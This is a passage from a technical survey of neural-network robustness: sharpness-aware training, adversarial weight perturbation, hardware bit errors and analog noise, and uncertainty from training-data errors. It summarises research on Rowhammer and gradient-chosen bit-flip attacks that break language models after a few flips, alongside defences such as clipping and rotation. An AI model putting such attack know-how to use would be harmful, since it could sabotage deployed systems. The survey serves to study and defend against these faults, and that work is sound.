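In a linear model, SAM changes only the size of each example's gradient. For the two-weight classifier from the first section, with $x=(1,\,0.5)$ and $\rho=0.2$, the worst weight change lowers the margin by $0.2\cdot\lVert x\rVert_2=0.22$. This raises $\sigma(-m)$ by 20% (from 0.182 to 0.218) for a correctly labeled example with margin 1.5, but by only 4% (from 0.818 to 0.849) for a mislabeled one with margin $-1.5$. SAM therefore gives relatively more weight to examples whose labels match the model's predictions, and early in training those labels are mostly correct.

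This explanation matters little in deep networks. Baek and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and applied SAM's weight change to one factor at a time. The figures are each method's highest test accuracy during training.

| Training | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.48% |
| SAM on $\sigma(-m)$ only | 54.13% |
| SAM on $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ only | 69.17% |
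| Full SAM | 69.47% |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs | 60.8% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from $\nabla_w f_w(x)$. Baek and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network, SAM changes this factor roughly as a penalty on the activations and the last layer's weights would. This agrees with the first section, where robustness to weight changes penalised whatever the weights multiply. Smaller activations and weights keep the network's outputs small, so correctly labelled examples still have a noticeable loss after the network has learned them, and a wrong label cannot cause an enormous loss.

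Adding the penalty directly to ordinary training recovered about half of SAM's advantage, so this explanation is also incomplete. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, look at individual weights. For weights where gradients from wrong labels dominate, SAM amplifies the gradients from correct labels more strongly, which reduces the influence of the wrong labels. They offer this as a complement to the earlier explanations, and their method SANER strengthens the effect. Finding the peaks in the table requires some correct labels, as does finding FLORAL's peak accuracy.

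### Rescaling changes sharpness but not predictions

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a basic objection to flatness before SAM existed. Many networks use the function $\max(0,z)$ between layers. In these networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the sharpness without changing any prediction.

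Networks that make the same predictions can differ in how much a small weight change raises their loss. For example, suppose a network with two weights predicts $w_2\max(0,\,w_1x)$ and has a single training example $x=1$ with a target of 1, so its loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights $(1,\,1)$ and $(3,\,\tfrac13)$ both have zero loss and give the same prediction for every input. The largest curvature at such a minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and 9.1 for the second. A weight change of length 0.1 can raise the loss to 0.011 for the first pair and 0.046 for the second. The weights $(100,\,0.01)$ also give the same predictions, but their curvature is about 10,000.

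Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling the weights of such a network can make the curvature at almost any minimum as large as one likes without changing the network's predictions. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region instead doesn't help, because that volume is infinite for every minimum. Networks with identical predictions generalise equally well, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. Sharpness could still help predict how well trained networks generalise, since training may rarely produce such lopsided weights.

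The main reply is to let each weight change in proportion to its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, call the result adaptive sharpness. One version is

$$\max_{v}\;L(w+v)-L(w)\quad\text{where}\quad \sum_j \Big(\frac{v_j}{w_j}\Big)^2\le\rho^2$$

In the example, changing the weights by fractions $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives the product $w_1w_2(1+u_1)(1+u_2)$, which is the same for $(1,\,1)$ and $(3,\,\tfrac13)$. Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different settings and measured the rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test performance. This correlation, which is 1 when both measures rank the networks in the same order, was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness.

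*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, so the product is $w_1^2w_2^2=1$ for both pairs. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves a similar result for a measure on a single layer. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* points out that scaling by layer is not always enough, because rescaling can also act on one unit at a time. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) makes its measure approximately independent of scale by changing each weight in proportion to its size.

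These replies fix the definition, but they don't show that flat minima generalise better. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and newer networks. Among 56 image models trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of another image model, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual pictures such as sketches.

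They also compared 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, but on one harder test their errors ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness had a correlation of at most 0.04 with those errors. Flatness therefore did not help in this experiment with the other meaning of model uncertainty, in which several models fit the data equally well and it is unclear which to choose.

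Andriushchenko and colleagues did find a strong link for one type of network on CIFAR-10, but only among copies trained with the same image augmentations. Sharpness often reflected the step size used in training, which can help or harm generalisation. These findings, like Baek and colleagues' experiments, weaken the claim that flatness causes SAM's accuracy gains, but they don't contradict the gains themselves.

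### Worst weights around worst inputs

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, combined weight changes with adversarial training on images. A harmful image change affects one picture, while a harmful weight change can raise the loss on all of them. Their method, AWP, nests one inside the other:

$$\min_w\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\lVert v_l\rVert\le\gamma\lVert w_l\rVert\ \text{for each layer } l$$

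The limit on $v$ in each layer is proportional to the size of that layer's weights, with $\gamma$ typically set to 0.005 or 0.01. This partly answers the rescaling objection, because multiplying a whole layer by 10 also multiplies its permitted change by 10. However, rescaling individual units still alters the result.

For each batch, AWP attacks the pictures with ten PGD steps, then changes the weights in one step to raise the loss on the attacked pictures. It calculates the training gradient at the changed weights, applies it and removes the earlier change. Training takes only about 8% longer, because the attack on the pictures already requires many gradients.

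Wu and colleagues designed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) after noticing that the loss landscape around the weights stayed flat until robust accuracy on test images peaked, then became sharper as robust overfitting set in. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, AWP raised peak accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack from 52.79% to 55.39%, and accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. The larger gain, at the end of training, comes from preventing overfitting, and keeping the best weights from ordinary adversarial training would already provide most of it.

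AWP raised the accuracy of five existing methods under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 3.1 points on larger networks. With extra data, it reached 60.05%, which ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020 but is well below the current record.

The direction of the weight change mattered greatly. Random changes had to be as large as the weights to flatten the loss landscape as much as AWP did at $\gamma=0.005$. Random changes up to 0.3 times the size of the weights barely improved robust accuracy, and those above 0.6 times reduced it.

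### When protecting the weights does harm

Training a network to resist large weight changes can reduce its protection against input changes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, trained the same network with AWP, using weight changes from an eighth to eight times the usual size. Small weight changes improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones reduced it significantly. They attribute the drop to the network's limited capacity, which forces it to give up some resistance to altered pictures in order to resist large weight changes.

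Wu and colleagues saw the same decline and attributed it to training becoming too difficult. The two explanations are compatible. If capacity is the limit, larger networks should tolerate larger weight changes, but Yu and colleagues used only one network size in this experiment.

To find out which pictures benefit from weight changes, they divided the attacked pictures by their current loss. Their loss stationary condition selects the pictures whose loss lies between two chosen values:

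$$\mathrm{LSC}[p,q]=\{x' : p\le\ell(f_w(x'),y)\le q\}$$

Changing the weights to raise the loss only on low-loss images was enough to stop robust overfitting. Doing the same for high-loss images did not stop it and lowered robust accuracy.

Their method, robust weight perturbation (RWP), therefore finds the weight change using only pictures with a loss below a threshold. It takes up to ten steps and stops early once every picture in the batch has a loss above the threshold. The training update then uses the whole batch. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to an 18% probability for the correct class, not much above the 10% from guessing. At the start of training almost every attacked picture has a higher loss than this, so RWP does not perturb the weights.

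The table shows results for a larger network on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a PGD attack that uses a different loss, named after Carlini and Wagner.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.52% | 55.47% | 54.51% |
| With AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 55.78% |
| With RWP | 86.86% | 62.87% | 56.62% |

RWP beats AWP by 4.3 points against standard PGD but by only 0.8 when the attack uses a different loss. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weakening the standard attack rather than from real robustness.

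*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives AutoAttack results for a nearly identical method with a threshold of 1.5. On the same type of network, it raised the best accuracy from 52.13% to 54.65%. AWP had reached 54.04% in Wu and colleagues' tests, so the advantage over AWP is probably small. Another method in Yu and colleagues' paper, which scaled small losses up to the threshold, scored 64.73% against PGD but only 35.00% against AutoAttack.

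That paper also reports that removing low-loss pictures from training stopped robust overfitting, while removing high-loss pictures did not. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work by Dong and colleagues had attributed the overfitting to high-loss pictures.

### Weight changes as the threat itself

Most of this research changes weights to improve generalisation and provides only indirect evidence about model uncertainty. Foret and colleagues chose the size of the weight change for its effect on accuracy, and Wu and colleagues for its effect on robustness to altered pictures. Neither group matched it to the errors of a real device. These methods probably still give some protection, because low curvature should make small weight errors less harmful. But the most effective form of SAM uses a different weight change for each example, whereas a faulty device has the same wrong weights for every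 input. RWP also improves on AWP by protecting less against the worst weight change.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, treat altered weights as the danger to guard against. They calculate how far an error in one layer can spread. Suppose every weight in a layer can change by up to 0.02, and the absolute values of the layer's inputs add up to 1.5. Each of its outputs can then change by at most $0.02\cdot1.5=0.03$. If the absolute weights into each unit of the next layer add up to at most 4, the error there is at most 0.12. If the final weights for two classes differ by a total of 5, the margin between those classes changes by at most 0.6. In general, the limit is

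$$\epsilon\;\lVert z\rVert_1\;\Big(\prod_{k}\lVert W^k\rVert\Big)\;\lVert W_i-W_j\rVert_1$$

where $z$ is the input to the altered layer, the product covers the layers between it and the last, and $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the final weights for the two classes. Each layer multiplies the error, so the limit can become very loose in a deep network.

A second theorem limits how much worse the network can do on new data than on training data when its weights change. Protection against weight changes adds a term that grows with the product of the layers' sizes. Tsai and colleagues therefore train with a loss in three parts:

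$$\text{ordinary loss}\;+\;\lambda\cdot\text{largest possible change in margin}\;+\;\mu\cdot\text{total size of the layers}$$

Tsai and colleagues tested a small four-layer network on handwritten digits by attacking its weights with 200 PGD steps. The best combination of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ gave about twice the accuracy of ordinary training, averaged over the sizes of weight change they tried. Each added term helped by itself, but the two worked better together. Experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. When the weights were rounded to 2 bits, the protected network lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary one. Training directly on weights altered by PGD, the closest equivalent to adversarial training on images, was not effective.

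## Weights altered after training: faulty and analog hardware

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network against the most harmful small change to its weights. Hardware errors are mostly random, and some are very large.

### How stored weights change

Quantisation, which rounds weights to a small number of bits, is the mildest change. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a step size, so rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. The error is the same every time the network runs, so training can account for it.

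Memory errors are less predictable. Running a chip's memory at a lower voltage saves energy, but below a certain voltage some cells return the wrong bit. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls. Accepting a 1% bit error rate would save about 30% of the memory's energy. Common error-correcting codes cannot repair two errors in the same 64-bit word, and at this rate 13.5% of words have at least two.

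Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a device and multiply inside the memory, so they use less energy moving data. Jacobson and colleagues list circuit noise, manufacturing variation and drift among the causes of error. The devices also have a limited number of conductance levels (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026, *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*).

Attackers can flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly activates certain rows of memory until nearby bits flip. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes this threat to language models, along with random flips caused by cosmic radiation.

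### A high bit and a low bit

The classifier from the first section has weights $(2,-1)$ and a margin of 1.5 on the input $(1,\,0.5)$. With a step size of 0.02, the device stores the first weight as the whole number 100.

| First weight | Bits | Whole number | Value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 01100100 | 100 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 01100101 | 101 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| Highest bit flipped | 11100100 | −28 | −0.56 | −1.06 |

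In the usual 8-bit code for signed numbers, the highest bit counts as −128. Flipping it moves the weight by 2.56, 256 times the largest possible rounding error, and makes the prediction wrong.

If every bit has a 1% chance of flipping, the average squared error is about 2,600 times that of rounding, and three quarters of it comes from the highest bit. Stutz and colleagues measured almost the same ratio in a real network. At a 1% bit error rate, the resulting weight errors were slightly larger than the weights. The brain tumour classifier that lost no accuracy when rounded to 16 bits is therefore poor evidence that a network can tolerate faulty memory.

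### Training with random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues combined three measures. The first is more careful rounding. Many systems drop the fraction when they convert a weight to a whole number. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead hardly changed a 4-bit network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 without bit errors, but with 0.05% bit errors it raised accuracy from 9.6%, no better than guessing, to 94.3%.

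The second measure, weight clipping, keeps every weight between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$ during training. The third is to train with random bit errors:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(w)+L(\tilde w)\big]$$

Here $\tilde w$ are the weights after rounding and then flipping each bit with probability $p$. Each training step computes one gradient with the bit errors and one without, then applies both to the unrounded weights. Training introduces bit errors only once the loss falls below a threshold, because errors from the beginning can prevent the network from learning.

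The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights. All rows use the careful rounding, and the clipping limits differ between layers.

| Training | No bit errors | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rounding only | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| With clipping | 95.0% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| With clipping and random bit errors ($p=1\%$) | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

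Clipping provides most of the protection. It reduces both the errors and the weights, so the relative errors do not shrink. Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping works by creating redundancy. Cross-entropy rewards confident predictions, and a network with small weights can only make them if many weights contribute to each score, so no single weight matters much. Label smoothing, which rewards less confidence, should then weaken the effect. With slightly looser clipping and 1% bit errors, smoothing did reduce accuracy, from 86.9% to 70.6%.

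The errors used in training have to be random. Some earlier methods measured which cells fail on a particular chip and trained on that pattern. When Stutz and colleagues trained on one fixed pattern with 2.5% errors, accuracy was 92.6% on the same pattern but 38.4% on random patterns with the same error rate. Networks trained on random errors also remained accurate under errors measured on real chips, reaching 92.4% on one chip at an error rate of about 2.75%.

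### "Incorruptible Neural Networks"

Jacobson and colleagues study analog noise, which shifts every weight a little instead of changing a few weights a lot. They add Gaussian noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the largest absolute weight in the same filter (the group of weights that produces one output channel). If the largest weight is 0.5 and $\sigma=0.02$, the typical error is 0.01. Making all the weights larger could protect the two-weight classifier against errors of a fixed size, but it doesn't help here because the noise grows with the weights.

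They defend the Gaussian model by arguing that each output sums many separate errors, so the total is close to Gaussian even if the individual errors are not. This is reasonable for analog noise but less so for bit flips, where one high-bit error can outweigh all the others.

Random noise depends on a different kind of sharpness from the one SAM targets. If every weight has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss near a minimum is approximately

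$$L(w)+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\sum_j\lambda_j$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the curvatures in the different directions. The worst change depends only on the largest curvature. Suppose a network has 100 weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other 99. The worst change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while random noise of the same typical length raises it by only 0.01 on average.

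It seems natural to train with the amount of noise expected in use, but Jacobson and colleagues argue for more. They prove that, with high probability, when $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is larger than $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ and both are small,

$$\text{noisy loss on new data at }\sigma_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\text{noisy training loss at }\sigma_{\text{train}}+h\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\right)$$

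The function $h$ increases with its argument. More training noise raises the first term on the right but lowers the second, so the limit may be lowest when the training noise exceeds the noise during use. This is only an upper limit, and the theorem assumes the same noise for every weight, whereas the experiments scale the noise separately for each filter. The main support for the claim is therefore experimental.

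Their noise training draws new random noise for each batch, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the clean weights. Unlike Stutz and colleagues, they do not add a gradient computed at the clean weights. The table shows CIFAR-100 accuracy for an 18-layer network. "Best" means the best training setting for each column, and the ramped versions gradually increase the size of the weight changes from zero.

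| Training | $\sigma_{\text{test}}=0.02$ | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Noise equal to test noise | 77.6% | 75.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| Best constant noise | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| Best constant SAM | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| Ramped noise | 78.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| Ramped SAM | 79.5% | 77.1% | 68.1% | 60.2% |

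The best training noise was always stronger than the test noise, but its advantage over equal noise was negligible at a test noise of 0.02 and only two points at 0.07, where accuracy varied by two to three points between draws of the noise. The evidence is stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes. With a test noise of 0.05, a network trained at 0.08 scored 54.3%, against 48.5% for one trained at 0.05. The network trained at 0.08 did worse on noisy training data, scoring 68.5% against 78.8%, so the extra noise helped it generalise rather than fit the data. The strongest training noise tested on this dataset was 0.08, so the best level may be higher.

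SAM was better when the noise was weak. Part of its advantage came from higher accuracy without noise, up to 81.2% compared with 79.3% for ordinary training. Larger SAM changes did not help against stronger noise. With the largest changes tested, accuracy at $\sigma_{\text{test}}=0.07$ was only 19.0%. Jacobson and colleagues found that large SAM changes push the network early in training into flat regions where the loss is still high but the gradients are tiny, so training stalls. Ramping avoids much of this problem and allowed SAM changes about three times as large.

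The pattern was similar in other architectures. At $\sigma_{\text{test}}=0.07$, constant noise training reached 51.1% in a 9-layer network and 64.9% in a 50-layer network. Ramping raised the 50-layer result to 69.4%, but improved a wide 16-layer network only from 66.2% to 67.2%. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the wide network's smoother loss landscape.

All these accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Jacobson and colleagues kept the weights from the point in training with the highest noisy test accuracy. This matters most for ordinary training and SAM, where noisy accuracy peaked and then fell, much as in robust overfitting. With strong noise training, noisy accuracy levelled off.

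### General noise or a model of the device

Earlier work on analog chips, such as a 2023 paper by Rasch and colleagues, simulates the errors of the intended hardware during training. This requires measuring the device, and Jacobson and colleagues question whether training should aim to match its noise.

One of their experiments suggests that the exact shape of the noise matters little. They tested networks under Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise. At the highest noise level, the best network trained with Gaussian noise scored 68.0%, and the best trained with Laplace noise scored 68.3%.

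They also simulated two kinds of analog memory: SONOS flash, which has small errors, and resistive memory (RRAM), whose errors are about ten times as large. In both, the size of the error depends on the weight's value, but the noise used in training did not have this dependence.

| Training | SONOS | RRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 65.6% |
| Best constant SAM | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| Ramped SAM | 80.8% | 66.2% |
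| Best constant noise | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Ramped noise | 78.9% | 74.3% |

General noise training recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on RRAM. On SONOS there was nothing to recover, since the device's errors did not reduce the ordinary network's accuracy. But Jacobson and colleagues did not train a network on the simulated errors of either device, so their results do not compare general noise training with device-specific training. A device model can also include faults that weight noise leaves out, such as imprecise conversion between digital and analog signals. General noise is the safer choice for a chip whose errors are unknown or vary between copies, because training on a fixed pattern of bit errors generalised badly.

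### Large language models

Retraining a large language model with noise takes a lot of computation. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) lists one large-scale attempt, by Büchel and colleagues in 2025, and reports that the analog language models studied so far have one to three billion weights. Li and colleagues avoid full retraining by leaving the original weights fixed on the analog chip and training only a small set of added LoRA weights to compensate for the chip's errors, in models of up to eight billion weights. The type of model may also matter. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, lose quality more gradually under analog weight noise than models that generate one word at a time. It attributes this to diffusion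 models fixing each word later in the process.

Liu and Chen flipped each bit in the main weight matrices of 8-bit digital models with a probability of 0.03%, and repeated this 1,000 times per model. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, and counted a value above 100 as a failure. The last column shows results for their defence, Rotated Robustness (RoR).

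| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Failures | Highest perplexity | Highest with RoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 0.2% | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.4 |

The models usually kept working after millions of bit flips, but occasionally a single flip made them fail. Liu and Chen traced several failures in a small model, OPT-125M, to weights that multiply the same activation. Its value reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The output error is the weight error times the activation, so the same flip causes about 30 times as much output error in these weights.

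RoR spreads large activations over many positions and adjusts the weights so that, apart from rounding, the layer's output stays the same. A rotation that spreads an activation of 6 evenly over four positions puts 3 in each, which halves the damage from any one flip. RoR requires no retraining, but reading a prompt takes 5% to 14% longer and generating each token takes 0.5% to 10% longer. QuaRot, an older rotation method designed to improve rounding, protected the models from random flips about equally well.

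### Chosen bit flips

A language model that tolerates random bit flips can still fail when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. Liu and Chen also used gradients to choose the most harmful bits, and all eight undefended models they tested failed after 2 to 18 flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports attacks that bring accuracy close to zero with a single flip. An attacker may not need to search the target model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) chose bits in language models and flipped the same bits in image-reading models built on them. The image-reading models lost at least half their accuracy.

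None of those undefended models had trained with bit errors, so Stutz and colleagues tested whether such training helps when an attacker chooses which bits to flip. Their attack adapts projected gradient descent to bits. After each step, it keeps only the largest weight changes and flips one bit in each of those weights. The table shows the lowest accuracy over 80 attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.5 million weights.

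| Training | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rounding only | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| With clipping | 79.5% | 39.2% | 16.1% |
| With clipping and random bit errors | 85.3% | 66.1% | 19.6% |
| With clipping and chosen bit errors | 84.8% | 73.8% | 22.6% |

Training on random bit errors worked almost as well as training on errors chosen by an attacker. In contrast, networks trained on images with random pixel noise had a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. The number of errors may explain the difference. Training with a 2% error rate flips about 880,000 bits at a time, including the highest bit of about 110,000 weights, while an attacker flips only a few hundred bits.

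Training on random errors does not always protect a network against chosen ones. On handwritten digits with 240 chosen flips, it gave an accuracy of 18.8%, compared with 68.8% for training on chosen errors. On Tiny-ImageNet, no method withstood 240 flips. A stronger attack might also lower the CIFAR-10 figures, since the clipped network scored 75.0% against an older attack with 320 flips, nearly twice its score in the table.

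Training on chosen weight errors is harder than adversarial training on images. Tsai and colleagues note that the attack and the defence both change the same weights, and Stutz and colleagues found the training very sensitive to the attack's settings. Making the network depend less on individual weights or activations seems more reliable. Clipping, applied during training, and RoR, applied afterwards, both do this, and both helped against random and chosen bit flips. With RoR, six of Liu and Chen's eight models survived 100 chosen flips, and the other two failed after 79 and 99.

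### Robust inputs and faulty weights

Adversarial training on images may make a network less tolerant of faulty weights. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained small networks on handwritten digits and set a growing share of their weights to zero to imitate memory cells stuck at zero. The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, and the gap was clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty.

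The experiment is small. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points. It had also trained for longer than the ordinary network. But Dangarikar and Merkel cite the same finding for fully connected networks from *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). Tsai, Hsu and colleagues also warn that testing only one kind of change can give a false sense of robustness.

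Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to a position that faults easily disturb. The weights could also play a part. In a linear model, input robustness implies a penalty on absolute weights, and such penalties tend to concentrate the model on a few weights, which could make it more sensitive to faults. Clipping instead spreads the model over many weights. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

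Training on weight errors does not protect a network against input errors either. When Stutz and colleagues flipped 0.1% of the bits in the input images, a network trained with clipping and weight errors reached 88.7% accuracy, while one trained with clipping alone reached 89.2%. Adding input errors to the training raised this accuracy to 92.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%. When they also trained on errors in the activations, clean accuracy fell to 90.8%.

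## Several possible models: carrying data errors through to the fit

A flipped bit changes a model's weights after training, while errors in the training data change the weights that training produces. A hospital that doesn't know which of its records are wrong also doesn't know which model the correct records would have produced. This is the kind of model uncertainty in which several models are compatible with the data.

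Database researchers call each version of the data that might be true a possible world. Training a model on each possible world gives a set of possible models. If these models disagree about a patient, that patient's result is subject to predictive multiplicity. Lockfisch and colleagues found such disagreement among networks with different random starting values, but it can also come from the data.

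### One uncertain point

Suppose a line through the origin has to fit the points $(1,\,1)$ and $(2,\,y)$, where $y$ is somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5. Least squares gives the slope

$$w=\frac{1\cdot1+2\cdot y}{1^2+2^2}=\frac{1+2y}{5}$$

The slope lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the prediction at 3 lies between 2.4 and 3.6. Because the slope is a linear function of $y$, its extremes come from the extremes of $y$.

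Now fix $y=2$ and let the second input $x_2$ range from 1.8 to 2.2:

$$w=\frac{1+2x_2}{1+x_2^2}$$

The slope runs from about 1.085 down to 0.925. It is no longer linear in the uncertain input, because that input also appears, squared, in the denominator. The endpoints still give the extreme slopes here, but they don't always. If the permitted range had included 0.62, the slope would have been highest there.

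### Exact ranges and boxes for wrong labels

*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) uses the simplicity of label errors in linear regression, where every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. In the example, the prediction at 3 is 0.6 times the first label plus 1.2 times the second. If at most one label is wrong, by up to 0.5, the worst case is an error in the second, which moves the prediction by 0.6. For larger datasets, the method calculates how far each label could move the prediction and changes the $k$ labels with the largest effects. This gives the exact range of possible predictions when at most $k$ labels are wrong, even if nobody knows which.

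In classification, a prediction is robust if no permitted set of changes can reverse it. The table shows the share of predictions that are robust for US mortgage decisions, for whether a person in Wisconsin earns more than $50,000, and for handwritten ones and sevens.

| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgages | Income | Ones and sevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.5% | 79.4% | 67.8% | 93.1% |
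| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

With 1% of labels in doubt, 38.7% of mortgage applicants could have received the opposite prediction. This is a worst-case figure, calculated by choosing the most damaging 1% of labels separately for each applicant. Accidental errors would rarely fall on exactly those labels, so they would probably change far fewer predictions.

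The result also depends on which possible worlds the analyst allows. Someone who thinks an income dataset reflects discrimination could assume that it understates what women should earn or that it overstates what men should earn, and the two assumptions permit different changes. No prediction was robust when 12% of the income labels could change without restriction, but more than 60% were robust when only white people's labels could change, and only from high to low income.

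The exact method needs a separate calculation for every new case, which took 383.5 seconds for 10,000 people. Meyer and colleagues offer a faster version that took 30.7 seconds. It finds the lowest and highest possible value of each weight once, which turns the set of models into a box, and then uses these intervals for every case.

A box includes combinations of weights that no dataset would produce. If the line in the example may have an intercept, it passes through both points, with slope $y-1$ and intercept $2-y$. The slope ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the intercept from −0.5 to 0.5. Every possible line passes through the first point, so every line predicts exactly 1 at the input 1. But the box also allows the highest slope with the highest intercept, and the lowest with the lowest, so it gives a range of 0 to 2. In one of Meyer and colleagues' comparisons, with 2% of labels in doubt, 80%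 of predictions were robust, but the box could not confirm any of them.

### ZORRO: gradient descent on a set of models

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZORRO, which tracks how the weights vary together. It writes the uncertain label as $2+0.5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The line with an intercept then has slope $1+0.5\varepsilon$ and intercept $-0.5\varepsilon$. At the input 1, the $\varepsilon$ terms cancel and the prediction is 1. At 3, the prediction is $3+\varepsilon$, which ranges from 2 to 4, whereas the box gives 1 to 5.

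A zonotope is the set of points that such expressions give as the symbols vary. Here it is a line segment in the plane of slopes and intercepts, and the box is a square around it. With more symbols, a zonotope in the plane is a symmetric polygon.

ZORRO runs gradient descent on these expressions instead of on single numbers. For the line through the origin, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, each step is

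$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-0.1\,(5w-5-\varepsilon)\;=\;0.5w+0.5+0.1\varepsilon$$

The slope starts at zero, becomes $0.5+0.1\varepsilon$, then $0.75+0.15\varepsilon$, and approaches $1+0.2\varepsilon$. This limit is a fixed point because another step leaves it unchanged. It covers the correct range of slopes, from 0.8 to 1.2.

Uncertain features are harder to handle. If the second input is $2+0.2\varepsilon$ and $y=2$, the first step gives $w=0.5+0.04\varepsilon$. The second step multiplies this weight by $5+0.8\varepsilon+0.04\varepsilon^2$, which produces terms in $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^3$. Every further step adds higher powers, and with many symbols the expressions grow exponentially. Solving for the weights directly is no easier. With only three uncertain entries in a table of ten rows, the formula for one prediction is a sum of ratios of polynomials, and finding the minimum and maximum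 of such a sum is computationally intractable in general.

ZORRO replaces each higher-power term with a new symbol, as if $\varepsilon^2$ could vary independently of $\varepsilon$ and even be negative. It also merges symbols to keep the expressions short. Both steps can only enlarge the set. With a poor merging rule, the set can grow forever, so Zhu and colleagues designed a rule that guarantees a fixed point and lets them solve for it directly. In the example, their equations give a slope range of about 0.913 to 1.087, slightly wider than the true range of 0.925 to 1.085.

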